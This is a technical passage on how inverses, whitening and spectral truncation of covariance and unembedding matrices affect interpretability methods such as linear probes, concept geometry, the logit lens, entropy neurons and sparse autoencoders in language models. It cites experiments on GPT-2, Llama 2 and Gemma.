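The larger eigenvalue of the sample covariance is about twice its true value, so its reciprocal is about half what it should be. The smaller eigenvalue is 1/67 of its true value, so its reciprocal is 67 times too large. A new point at $(1, -1)$ is only 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, but whitening with the sample covariance puts it 11.6 away.

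With many coordinates, the problem persists in much larger samples. For $p$ independent coordinates of variance one and $n$ examples, both large, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 that the sample eigenvalues spread from $(1-\sqrt{p/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$. With 4,096 coordinates and 6,400 examples, as in the held-out test on birth years, they range from 0.04 to 3.24 even if every true eigenvalue is 1. Whitening then stretches the weakest direction fivefold because of sampling error alone. When $n = p$, the lower end of the range is zero.

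### Shrinkage

The simplest fix adds a constant $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue $\ell_i$ before inverting. This is the ridge filter again, with the factor $\ell_i/(\ell_i + \alpha)$. Adding $\alpha$ also raises the large eigenvalues, which are already too large in the sample covariance. In 2004 Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published an estimator that instead moves every eigenvalue the same fraction $\rho$ of the way towards their average, to $(1-\rho)\ell_i + \rho\bar{\ell}$. They estimate from the data the $\rho$ that minimizes the expected squared error in the covariance matrix. Their 2020 nonlinear estimator adjusts each eigenvalue separately.

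In the example, with $\alpha$ and $\rho$ picked for illustration:

| Covariance | Eigenvalues | Distance of $(1,-1)$ after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 1 | 1.4 |
| Sample | 2.015, 0.015 | 11.6 |
| Sample, plus $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2.115, 0.115 | 4.2 |
| Sample, moved halfway to the average | 1.515, 0.515 | 2.0 |

All of these estimators keep the sample's eigenvectors, which here are the chance result of three draws. Only making the eigenvalues equal would remove the eigenvectors' influence.

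### Whitening against spurious correlations

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, recommend whitening for classification probes that rely on a misleading cue. Their argument starts from the L2 penalty. If $v_k$ is a probe's weight on the $k$-th whitened coordinate, then the penalty on its original weights is

$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\ell_k}$$

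where $\tau$ is the penalty's strength. Using a high-variance direction therefore costs less. If an easy but misleading cue varies a lot, a penalized probe will lean on it. After whitening, every direction costs the same.

They tested this on three standard benchmarks, each with a cue that usually agrees with the correct label. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They fine-tuned a network on each task, fitted a logistic probe to its last layer, and measured the probe's accuracy on the worst group (such as waterbirds on land).

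| Benchmark | Label | Misleading cue | Network | Effect of whitening on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | ResNet-50 | +13.5 points |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | ResNet-50 | Significant gain |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | BERT | No significant change |

Holstege and colleagues tuned the L2 penalty over 24 values for every probe. This tuning could not reveal the problem because the validation data contained the same misleading correlation. Whitening, however, does not require knowing about the correlation.

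One Waterbirds result fits their explanation poorly. Whitening beat standardization by 23.6 points, which puts standardization about 10 points below no preprocessing. Yet they also found that standardization reduces the reliance on high-variance directions, though less than whitening does. If this reliance were the whole problem, standardization should have scored between no preprocessing and whitening.

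They whitened with the nonlinear Ledoit-Wolf estimator, and an appendix compares it with the raw sample covariance. In simulations with 1,000 examples, raw whitening did badly when the number of noise coordinates was close to 1,000. Their theorem for the case with more noise coordinates than examples explains why. The squared length of the probe's weights on noise scales as $\psi/(\psi-1)$, where $\psi$ is the number of noise coordinates divided by the number of examples. This factor is 2 at $\psi = 2$ but 101 at $\psi = 1.01$. The problem is smaller with far fewer noise coordinates, because the noise can seldom fit the training labels, and with far more, because the fit spreads over many small weights.

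Shrunken and raw covariance did not differ significantly on the three benchmarks, but this is weak evidence about probes on language models, because all three benchmarks have more examples than features. Waterbirds has more than two images for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 features, CelebA has about 80, and MultiNLI has over 200 examples for each of BERT's usual 768. Whitening with the raw covariance is riskiest when the number of examples is about equal to the number of features, as with 4,000 labelled sentences and hidden states of 4,096 dimensions.

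Whitening also changes what the probe's own penalty does. For a least-squares probe, the weight on a direction was $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}/(\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n)$. Whitening with the sample covariance sets every $\sigma_v^2$ to 1, so $\lambda$ shrinks all the weights by the same factor and no longer affects the direction. Converted back to the original coordinates, the probe points along the unpenalized solution whatever $\lambda$ is. Anyone who whitens first and then carefully tunes a ridge penalty has moved the choice that matters into the covariance estimate. (A logistic probe still turns as its penalty grows, but towards the linear discriminant instead of the difference of means.)

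In experiments by Emneby and colleagues, the unpenalized solution failed to steer Llama-2-7B, and ridge's preference for high variance helped. This does not contradict the results of Holstege and colleagues, because they wanted accurate predictions on unusual images and did not test whether the network uses the directions they found. They acknowledge that whitening assumes the high-variance features are the misleading ones, which would be a risky default for interpretation.

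### An inner product that training leaves open

Researchers also whiten the rows of the unembedding matrix to compare concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the observation that the angle between two concept directions is not well defined. The logit of token $y$ is $\lambda^T\gamma(y)$, where $\lambda$ is the final hidden state (in this subsection a vector, not a penalty) and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's unembedding vector. Replacing every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-T}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves all the logits unchanged. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it cannot determine $A$. Because the angles depend on $A$, training does not determine them uniquely either, which violates Hadamard's second condition.

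To choose among the possible geometries, they add a requirement. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all such pairs orthogonal. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This narrows the choice to a family with one free positive number per dimension, or 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. They write that they have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

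$$\langle \bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C = \bar\gamma_W^T\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z$$

This is the ordinary dot product after whitening.

Among 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, including verb forms and translations between languages, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to be related concepts. Consistent with this, adding the male-to-female vector to the final hidden state for "Long live the" made "queen" replace "king" as the top prediction but barely changed the odds of "King" against "king".

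The intervention is weaker evidence than it looks. No layer follows the final hidden state, so adding $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ to it changes the log-odds of two tokens by exactly the causal inner product of $\bar\gamma_W$ with the difference between their unembedding vectors. The intervention therefore measures the same near-orthogonality again, on individual word pairs.

### Animals as polytopes

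Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to concepts without an opposite, such as "animal". They give each concept a vector $\ell$ with a definite length. If such vectors exist exactly, a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} becomes a polytope, a solid with one corner per member, and hierarchies become right angles:

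$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$$

Intuitively, making "animal" more likely should not favour mammals over birds. The test of this used Gemma-2B, whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers, and 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

The covariance over the whole vocabulary involves no sampling, but Park and colleagues also need a covariance estimated from a sample of words. To find a concept's vector, they multiply the average of its whitened word vectors by the inverse covariance of those words. Some concepts have only about 50 words, and one of the tests uses 35 of them for fitting. The covariance of 35 words has at most 34 nonzero eigenvalues out of 2,048. A plain pseudoinverse would keep only the directions in which the words differ and discard whatever they share outside those directions,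 which is most of what the vector should capture. Park and colleagues use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which raises the 2,014 or more zero eigenvalues to a common positive value and so keeps the shared part.

### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code with the same settings on three cases that should not have shown this structure. The first used lists of words for emotions, where they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. The second used five categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. The third replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. The plots showed much the same right angles in all three cases, and polytopes in the last two.

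They give two mathematical reasons. First, polytopes are hard to avoid, because any five points that don't all lie in the same three-dimensional flat are the corners of a simplex, the simplest polytope. Second, in 2,048 dimensions, another random vector has almost no chance of falling inside that simplex.

The right angles come from whitening. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening makes all the token vectors orthogonal (apart from a small correction for centring), and then any invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem. Golechha and colleagues take six tokens, declare $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be "bleggs" and $a$ to be a "lant", and write the blegg vector as $a + b + c$. The first relation fails for this sum, because $(a+b+c)\cdot(a - (a+b+c)) = -2$. But Park and colleagues prescribe a length that makes the blegg vector the average, $(a+b+c)/3$, and the product is then $\frac{1}{3}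 - \frac{1}{3} = 0$, so the objection still holds.

Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so exact orthogonality is impossible. Golechha and colleagues point out that random vectors in $n$ dimensions are still nearly orthogonal, with cosines of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.022 for Gemma. One can go further and show that whitening brings about this level of orthogonality in trained vectors too. For $k$ centred vectors $g_i$ whose covariance has eigenvalues $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$,

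$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}(g_i \cdot g_j)^2 = \sum_m \ell_m^2, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \|g_i\|^2 = \sum_m \ell_m$$

If the vectors have similar lengths, the typical cosine is therefore $\sqrt{\sum \ell_m^2}\,/\sum \ell_m$. Whitening makes all the eigenvalues equal, which reduces this to its minimum, $1/\sqrt{n}$. So whitening makes word vectors as orthogonal on average as they can be, whatever the network has learned.

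### The reply, and what survived it

Kiho Park replied to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier and shorter version of the critique. Park pointed out that the emotion plot never estimated a vector for joy. Using the critics' own word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. That is ten times the chance level, but positive, so the two are still not opposites. Park also agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and described new ones:

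| Words used for parent and child | Real unembeddings | Shuffled unembeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Child's words are among the parent's | Orthogonal | Orthogonal |
| Separate words for parent and child | Orthogonal | Not orthogonal |

Shuffling assigns each word another word's vector, so "animal" becomes a random set of words and "mammal" a random subset of it. This subset relation is enough to produce a right angle if all word vectors are orthogonal with squared length $L$. Suppose the parent vector $p$ averages $m$ words and the child vector $c$ averages some of those same words. Then $p \cdot c$ and $p \cdot p$ both equal $L/m$, so $p \cdot (c - p) = 0$. Most of the original evidence could therefore have come from the parent and child lists sharing words such as "dog".

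If the child's words are not on the parent's list, $p \cdot c$ is zero and $p \cdot (c-p)$ is $-L/m$, so $p$ and $c-p$ are no longer orthogonal. This is also why Park found no orthogonality when pairing concepts with random parents. High dimension makes unrelated vectors orthogonal to each other, but the theorem is about the angle between $p$ and $c-p$.

With real unembeddings and separate words, the vectors are orthogonal only if new mammals project onto the animal vector about as strongly as the animals used to fit it. That they do is a real finding about Gemma. It agrees with another test by Park and colleagues, in which held-out words projected onto their concept's vector at close to the predicted strength, but at close to zero after shuffling. Golechha and colleagues call the results "a trivial consequence" of whitening and high dimension, which seems right for the polytopes and the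 original right angles but too strong for the split-word test.

The nonsense categories were not entirely random either, since ChatGPT wrote the lists and they consist mostly of concrete objects. A reader of the earlier post instead drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and still got simplices, though they were smaller than those for animals and the right angles were less distinct.

A later paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), suggests that the hierarchy is in the vectors but has a simpler origin. It derives the hierarchy from how often words appear near each other. In word2vec, a much older and simpler method for representing words, successive principal components separate WordNet's categories from coarse to fine, and the same pattern holds in large language models. Computing principal components doesn't require inverting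 a covariance, so this evidence avoids the objection to whitening. The paper concludes that the geometry is robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses the weaker inference, taking causal inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. After whitening, unrelated vectors give values near zero by default, so only values well above the level for shuffled words are informative.

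### Weights and patterns in brain imaging

An inverse covariance can mislead even when it is known perfectly. Haufe and colleagues showed this in 2014 for decoders, the linear probes that neuroscientists fit to brain recordings. A decoder may put a large weight on a channel that contains no signal, because that channel helps cancel noise in another.

Kia and Passerini (2016), in *Interpretability in Linear Brain Decoding*, work through Haufe's two-channel example. The signal is $+1.5$ or $-1.5$ in channel 1 and absent from channel 2. The noise in the two channels has the covariance

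$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The class means differ by $\delta = (3, 0)$, and the best linear decoder is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is proportional to $(1, 2)$. Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1, even though only channel 1 carries the signal. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 lowers the noise variance from 1.02 to $1.02 - 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.42$ without changing the signal. Someone who read the weights as a map of the brain would wrongly locate the signal mainly in channel 2.

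Kia and Passerini then varied a lasso penalty, which charges for the absolute size of the weights and tends to set some of them to zero:

| Penalty | Weights (channel 1, channel 2) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45, 0.89 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 0.46, 0.87 | 98.8% |
| 100 | 0.58, 0.81 | 98.4% |
| 250 | 0.99, 0.02 | 93.1% |
| 500 | 1, 0 | 92.9% |

Accuracy is slightly higher at a penalty of 10 than at any other, but the weights there are about as misleading as with no penalty. Getting the correct map lowers accuracy by six points. The lasso finds it here because it favors maps with few channels, and the correct map in this example happens to have few.

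Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction that doesn't require choosing a penalty. It converts the weights $w$ into a pattern $a$ by multiplying by the covariance of the recordings:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance of a channel with the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output. The signal adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance of channel 1, so for $w = (1, 2)$ the numerator is $(3.27 - 0.6,\; -0.3 + 0.3) = (2.67, 0)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$, as it should be. This calculation multiplies by the covariance matrix instead of inverting it, so it doesn't divide by a small eigenvalue.

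The pattern still depends on the decoder. The strongest lasso penalty gives the weights $(1, 0)$, whose pattern is $(1, -0.09)$ because the output now contains noise that channel 2 shares. The transform recovers the true pattern only if the decoder's output is uncorrelated with the remaining noise, and regularization can make them correlated. The transform also can't separate a signal from whatever accompanies it, so if a waterbird probe relies on water in the background, its pattern would prominently include water.

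A pattern also does not show what a network uses. The pattern of an unpenalized regression probe, $\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w$, points in the same direction as a ridge probe with an extremely strong penalty. Emneby and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B best with an intermediate penalty, so the pattern is probably not the best direction for an edit either.

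## The unembedding matrix: which part of its spectrum is read

Park and colleagues whitened the rows of the unembedding matrix to compare concepts. Researchers more often use the same matrix to turn hidden states from the middle of a network into words. In the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist introduced this method and called it the logit lens.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the state $h_\ell$ after some layer $\ell$ before the last:

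$$z_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens only multiplies by $W_U$, so it involves no inversion that would need regularizing. nostalgebraist tried it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The top tokens often started as nonsense or rough guesses and settled on the final prediction well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" at an earlier layer and "oregressive" later on.

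Inferring what the state contains from the scores is an inverse problem. Very different states can give nearly the same scores, and a word missing from the top of the list may still be present in the state in a form that $W_U$ does not pick up. nostalgebraist describes an extreme case, a network that rotates its vector arbitrarily at every layer. It could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes and lose no information, but the lens would return gibberish.

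The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 isn't like that. Each layer adds to the running vector, which tends to keep the axes the same, and training uses weight decay, which is almost an L2 penalty on the network's own weights and favours many small changes over one large one. If that is right, the lens needs no penalty of its own partly because the network had one in training. (The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens instead estimate a correction for each layer.)

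### What the scores leave out

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. Suppose a model has three tokens and two-dimensional hidden states, and the rows of $W_U$ are $(10, 1)$, $(10, 0)$ and $(10, -1)$. The singular values are 17.3 along the first axis and 1.4 along the second. Moving the state by 1 along the first axis raises every logit by 10, so the direction with the largest singular value has no effect on the probabilities. Centring $W_U$, which means subtracting the average row from each row, reduces that singular value to zero. Without centring, a singular value measures a direction's effect on the logits and may be a poor guide to its effect on predictions.

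Normalization also discards the length of the state, so doubling $h$ leaves the scores unchanged. Many normalization steps then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. nostalgebraist left this factor out of the plots, while Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, multiplied it into $W_U$ before computing the singular values. "The spectrum of the unembedding matrix" can therefore mean two different lists of singular values for the same model.

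The unembedding matrix passes very little along its directions with small singular values to the logits. In the smallest GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. A state can therefore have a large component along the last dozen directions that hardly shows in the logits.

Not all models show this drop. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, report condition numbers for the centred matrices of 22.6 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 14.4 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base and 79.4 in SmolLM2-360M. Even in SmolLM2, the weakest direction is 1.3% as strong as the strongest, and PyTorch's default cutoff for the pseudoinverse would keep every direction in all three matrices. In GPT-2, that cutoff is 0.6% of the largest singular value and may well remove the weakest dozen directions.

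### Three ways back from tokens to a state

Write the unembedding matrix as $W_U = USV^T$ and the logits as $z$. Two simple ways back to a hidden state are the transpose and the pseudoinverse:

$$W_U^T z = \sum_i s_i\,(u_i \cdot z)\,v_i, \qquad W_U^{+} z = \sum_i \frac{u_i \cdot z}{s_i}\,v_i$$

If the logits came from a state $h$ without error, the pseudoinverse returns $h$, except for any part in the null space. The transpose returns each component multiplied by $s_i^2$. With singular values of 10 and 0.1, it turns the state $(1, 1)$ into $(100, 0.01)$, so the weak component nearly disappears.

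The transpose has no explicit penalty, but apart from its overall scale, it is the limit of the ridge inverse as the penalty grows. Ridge multiplies $u_i \cdot z$ by $s_i/(s_i^2+\lambda)$, which approaches $s_i/\lambda$ for large $\lambda$, and the transpose multiplies it by $s_i$. Models such as GPT-2, which use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, also use the transpose. To turn a token into a vector, they look up its row of $W_U$, which is the same as multiplying the transpose by a vector with a 1 for that token and 0 elsewhere.

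Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, had to choose between the two. They wanted to describe a network's weights as lists of words, and some of those weights act on hidden states through a dot product $x \cdot y$. Such a product can be rewritten in terms of tokens:

$$x \cdot y = (W_U x) \cdot (W_U^{+T} y)$$

In exact arithmetic this holds for the pseudoinverse but fails for the transpose, which puts $W_U y$ in the second bracket. But a list of 50,257 scores is too long to read, so Dar and colleagues kept only the $k$ largest entries of each list and checked how well the product of the shortened lists matched the true one. With random vectors and $k = 1{,}000$, the transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudoinverse 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match.

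A likely reason is that the pseudoinverse puts different tokens at the top of the two lists. $W_U x$ emphasizes the strong directions and $W_U^{+T} y$ the weak ones. Two unrelated lists of 1,000 tokens out of 50,257 share only about 20, and a token contributes to the shortened product only if it is on both. The full product is correct because it sums tens of thousands of small terms, and the cutoff discards nearly all of them.

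At larger $k$, the pseudoinverse scores better than the transpose instead, since it is exact when all entries are kept. In GPT-2 large, the pseudoinverse's score varied erratically with $k$ but was usually higher. Dar and colleagues still recommend the transpose there because it is more predictable. For real hidden states, the two scored about the same at small $k$, so the choice matters most for vectors unlike those the network produces.

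They did use the pseudoinverse when no person had to read the result. They converted hidden states of GPT-2 medium to token scores, then used the pseudoinverse of the smaller GPT-2's matrix to convert the scores to hidden states for that model. They fed these to the smaller model's last three layers, which they had trained to classify film reviews. Three of 11 runs reached about 70% accuracy, and the others were not significantly better than guessing. They don't report the same experiment with the transpose.

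The third way back is to search for the state. Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed*, the documentation of a software library for lenses, describes a function that looks for the hidden state whose predicted probabilities $q(h)$ are closest to a target distribution $p$:

$$h^* = \arg\min_h \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, q(h)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. The search starts from the least-squares solution and by default runs for at most 1,000 steps. Least squares weights an error of 1 in an implausible token's logit as heavily as the same error in the top token's logit, whereas KL divergence weights errors roughly by probability.

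| Way back | Weak directions | Constant added to all logits | What the user can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | Shrinks them | Changes the answer | Nothing |
| Pseudoinverse | Amplifies errors in them | Changes the answer | Cutoff |
| Search | Leaves them near the starting value | Affects only the start | Start, tolerance, steps, prior |

The entry for weak directions in the last row is an inference from how such searches work. Moving along a direction that hardly changes the probabilities hardly lowers the divergence, so the search can meet its tolerance while that component is still near its value from the least-squares start. The Tuned Lens function accepts a prior distribution over hidden states to regularize the result, but the prior's default weight is 0.0, so by default there is no explicit penalty, only an implicit one from early stopping.

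### Removing bands of the spectrum

A truncated inverse of $W_U$ loses any information the network keeps in the weak directions. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, tested whether Llama 2 models use these directions by deleting parts of the hidden state while the model ran. He sorted the singular directions of $W_U$ by strength and divided them into 20 equal bands, each with 256 directions in the 13-billion-parameter version. He called the weakest band "dark" and measured how the model's average loss on 405 short texts changed as he kept more bands.

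The dark band holds more than noise. When he filtered the output of the MLP in layer 3 (counting from 0), the loss stayed poor until he restored the last 5% of the directions.

The attention sink explains this. An attention head spreads a fixed total of attention over earlier tokens, even when it has nothing useful to fetch. Models learn to send the surplus to the first position, which holds a marker for the beginning of the text. Cancedda found that the layer-3 MLP writes a vector with a very large norm there, almost entirely in the dark band. The vector attracts surplus attention through most of the network, and the last few layers erase it. Placing it in the dark band makes sense because what idle heads copy from that position should disturb the next-token prediction as little as possible.

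A swap experiment supports this account. Cancedda replaced a component with the one from the same position in an unrelated text, instead of deleting it. The first position has the same state in every text because nothing comes before it, so the swap changed every position except that one. Restoring the dark band no longer produced a sudden improvement, but the improvement returned when he filtered only the first position.

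He then kept the dark band and deleted the bands just above it. Removing 25% of the directions after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. He counts this as low, and generated text stayed coherent when he removed 10 or 20%. But the 25% removal multiplies the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens its prediction is spread over, by 1.3, so these bands also contribute to its predictions.

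Truncation is safe when the true solution is small in the weak directions, as with O'Leary's photographs. At the first position of Llama 2, however, most of the hidden state lies in the directions where $W_U$ is weakest. A logit lens applied at that position in a middle layer would give scores for the small part of the vector outside those directions.

### Neurons that act through the weak directions

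The swap experiment cannot show that the dark band does nothing at other positions. A component taken from another text has about the usual size, so the swap would largely preserve any mechanism that depends on the component's size rather than its content. Stolfo and colleagues found such a mechanism in the last layer.

Some neurons in the final MLP have large output weights but little effect on the logits. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training should have shrunk those weights if the neurons did nothing. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen directions where the unembedding matrix's singular values drop to zero.

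Neurons that write in directions $W_U$ maps to zero can still influence the prediction through normalization. Suppose the visible part of a state has length 1 and gives the more likely of two tokens a lead of 4 logits, which is a probability of 98%. If a neuron adds a component of length $\sqrt{3}$ in a direction that $W_U$ maps to zero, the state's total length grows from 1 to 2. Normalization then divides by twice as much, which halves the lead to 2 logits. The same token is still more likely, but its probability falls to 88%. Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons, after the entropy, or spread, of the predicted distribution.

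To test this, they fixed a neuron at its average value and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens, once normally and once with the normalization's divisor held constant. For 100 random neurons, holding the divisor constant made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. In repeated text, capping the strongest of the six at its earlier average cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The neuron evidently keeps the model from becoming overconfident when it detects a repetition.

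Projecting an entropy neuron's weights onto the vocabulary gives a nearly flat list of scores, so an interpreter would reasonably think the neuron unimportant. This is erased content without any inversion. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where they measured the weakest 40 of 4,096 directions.

The same study describes a neuron in Pythia 410M whose visible effect is easy to misread. The neuron lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text, rather than further away as one would expect, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

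The weak end of the spectrum therefore has a function, at least in GPT-2 and Llama 2. The two mechanisms found there handle attention and confidence, and neither seems to store the meaning of particular words. A truncated inverse may be good enough for finding which words a state suggests, but it would remove the directions needed to study confidence.

### Frequent tokens at both ends

*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), a paper on search and text comparison, appears to reach the opposite conclusion about the tail. It used a language model's final hidden state as a summary of a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The logit lens, applied to these vectors, returned mostly words like "the" and "a", whatever the text was about.

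To find where these words come from, they built the state of an "average" token by applying the pseudoinverse to the log frequencies of tokens in a large corpus. They then deleted one singular direction at a time and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The changes were largest at both ends of the spectrum.

The peak at the weak end does not come from dividing by tiny singular values. The component along $v_i$ is $(u_i \cdot \log \hat p)/s_i$, where $\hat p$ is the vector of token frequencies. Deleting this component changes the logit of token $j$ by $s_i$ times the component times the $j$-th entry of $u_i$, so $s_i$ cancels.

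A more serious doubt is that they left out the constant that separates log probabilities from logits. Log frequencies are all negative, so they contain a large common offset, which has no effect on softmax but does affect this measurement. Frequent tokens were far more sensitive than rare ones, which is evidence against a pure offset. It isn't decisive, because the measure divides by the size of the logits. The same shift would count 3.5 times as much for a token that makes up 1% of text (log frequency −4.6) as for one that occurs once in ten million (−16).

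The benchmark results don't depend on the average token. The method, EmbedFilter, keeps a window in the middle of the spectrum and deletes both ends. It raised the average score over 49 datasets in all 18 combinations of model, prompt and window size, by 2.4 to 14.1%. The largest gain was from 46.0 to 52.6 points, in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With another prompt for the same model, Wu and colleagues compared different ways of discarding half of the 896 dimensions:

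| What they removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.1 |
| Both ends of the spectrum | 54.6 |
| The weakest half | 53.2 |
| The strongest half | 47.5 |
| The middle half | 47.1 |
| A random half of the original coordinates | 49.3 |

Removing only the weakest half gives about 70% of the improvement. In one variant they deleted the directions with the largest measured effect on frequent tokens, and they regard its score as the method's theoretical upper limit. It scored 54.2, slightly below the plain window, so the measured effect on frequent tokens does not perfectly predict which directions are best to remove. They also shifted the window's position for one of the three models, Mistral.

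Cancedda damaged Llama 2 by deleting weak directions in the middle of a computation. EmbedFilter deletes them after the last layer, when no attention head will use them and the only remaining step is to compare texts. Directions that are essential to the network's computation can still make its output less useful, so the right truncation rank for $W_U$ depends on the purpose.

### How the readout's scaling changes the features found

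The singular values matter even without truncation. Xiao and Wilson showed this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned features and are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error. If an autoencoder trains on logits, an error $e_i$ along the $i$-th singular direction adds $s_i^2 e_i^2$ to the loss. With singular values of 100 and 1, the same error counts 10,000 times as much in the strong direction as in the weak one.

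To remove this weighting, they set all the singular values to 1 and left the directions as they were:

$$r = UV^T(h - \mu)$$

Here $U$ and $V$ come from the centred unembedding matrix and $\mu$ is the mean state. The rescaled vector $r$ and the centred logits can each be computed from the other, so any difference in the learned features comes from the scaling.

They first used artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, two of them active at a time. The score is the average cosine similarity between the learned and the true features. At a condition number of 100, training on logits scored 0.506 and training on $r$ scored 0.913. When the singular values were equal, training on logits also scored 0.913, but its score fell steadily as the condition number grew.

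The result depends on where the features come from, though. In a second experiment, with less data and less training, they built the sparse features either before or after the scaling, with the condition number fixed at 100:

| Features are sparse in | Trained on logits | Trained on $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| The unscaled state | 0.503 | 0.836 |
| The logits | 0.836 | 0.482 |

The two high scores agree because both cases give the autoencoder identical inputs. Removing the scaling helps if the network's features are sparse before the readout and hurts about as much if they are sparse after it. For a real network, nobody knows in advance which is true, and nobody can tell from the singular values alone.

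The true features are unknown in the three language models with the condition numbers given earlier, so Xiao and Wilson could only measure reconstruction. Training on $r$ reconstructed the unscaled state better in all 18 combinations of model, task and sparsity level, and training on logits reconstructed the logits better in 17. Each method did best on roughly the error it was trained to minimize. The advantage of $r$ on the unscaled state was largest in SmolLM2, which has the highest condition number.

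This has little practical effect for most researchers, who train sparse autoencoders on hidden states. These three unembedding matrices have no null space, so $r$ is just a rotated version of the hidden state. In one SmolLM2 setting, autoencoders trained on the two explained 63.97% and 63.92% of the variance. The scaling becomes a hidden regularization choice when someone trains on logits to study a model's decisions, because the autoencoder uses its few features for the strongest directions.

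### Building the inverse into the model

All of these choices arise because the matrix that turns tokens into states and the one that turns states into tokens are not inverses of each other. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, a paper from February, proposed training models in which they are. Their method, Pseudo-Inverse Tying, builds both matrices from a shared table $Z$ with perpendicular columns of length one, and a smaller invertible matrix $T$:

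$$E = ZT^{-1}, \qquad W_U = ZT$$

Here $E$ has one row per token, like $W_U$, and $T$ is symmetric. Since $Z^TZ = I$, we have $W_U^T E = T Z^T Z T^{-1} = I$, and $E^T$ is exactly the pseudoinverse of $W_U$. The model therefore already includes the map from scores back to states, so nobody has to choose a cutoff.

The inverse can still be unstable. The singular values of $W_U$ are the eigenvalues of $T$, so if training makes one of them tiny, $T^{-1}$ amplifies errors along the corresponding direction. Gu and colleagues mention limiting the entries that control these values, but only as an option.

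They compared the method with ordinary tying, where the two matrices are equal. When they continued training existing models, the method gave a lower training loss in six of seven cases, for example 2.76 instead of 3.48 for a Granite model with 350 million parameters. When they trained three models from scratch, it gave a higher loss every time, and in the largest model the loss was 4.17 instead of 2.91. By default they freeze $Z$ at its starting value, which is random when training from scratch. This may be why the constraint raises the loss so much in those models.

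They also report that the input and output sides of the ordinary models differ, with cosine distances of 0.008 to 0.12, compared with zero for their own method. The cause is unclear. Their measure compares the orthogonal factors of the input and output matrices, and these factors should be identical under ordinary tying, which uses the same matrix on both sides.

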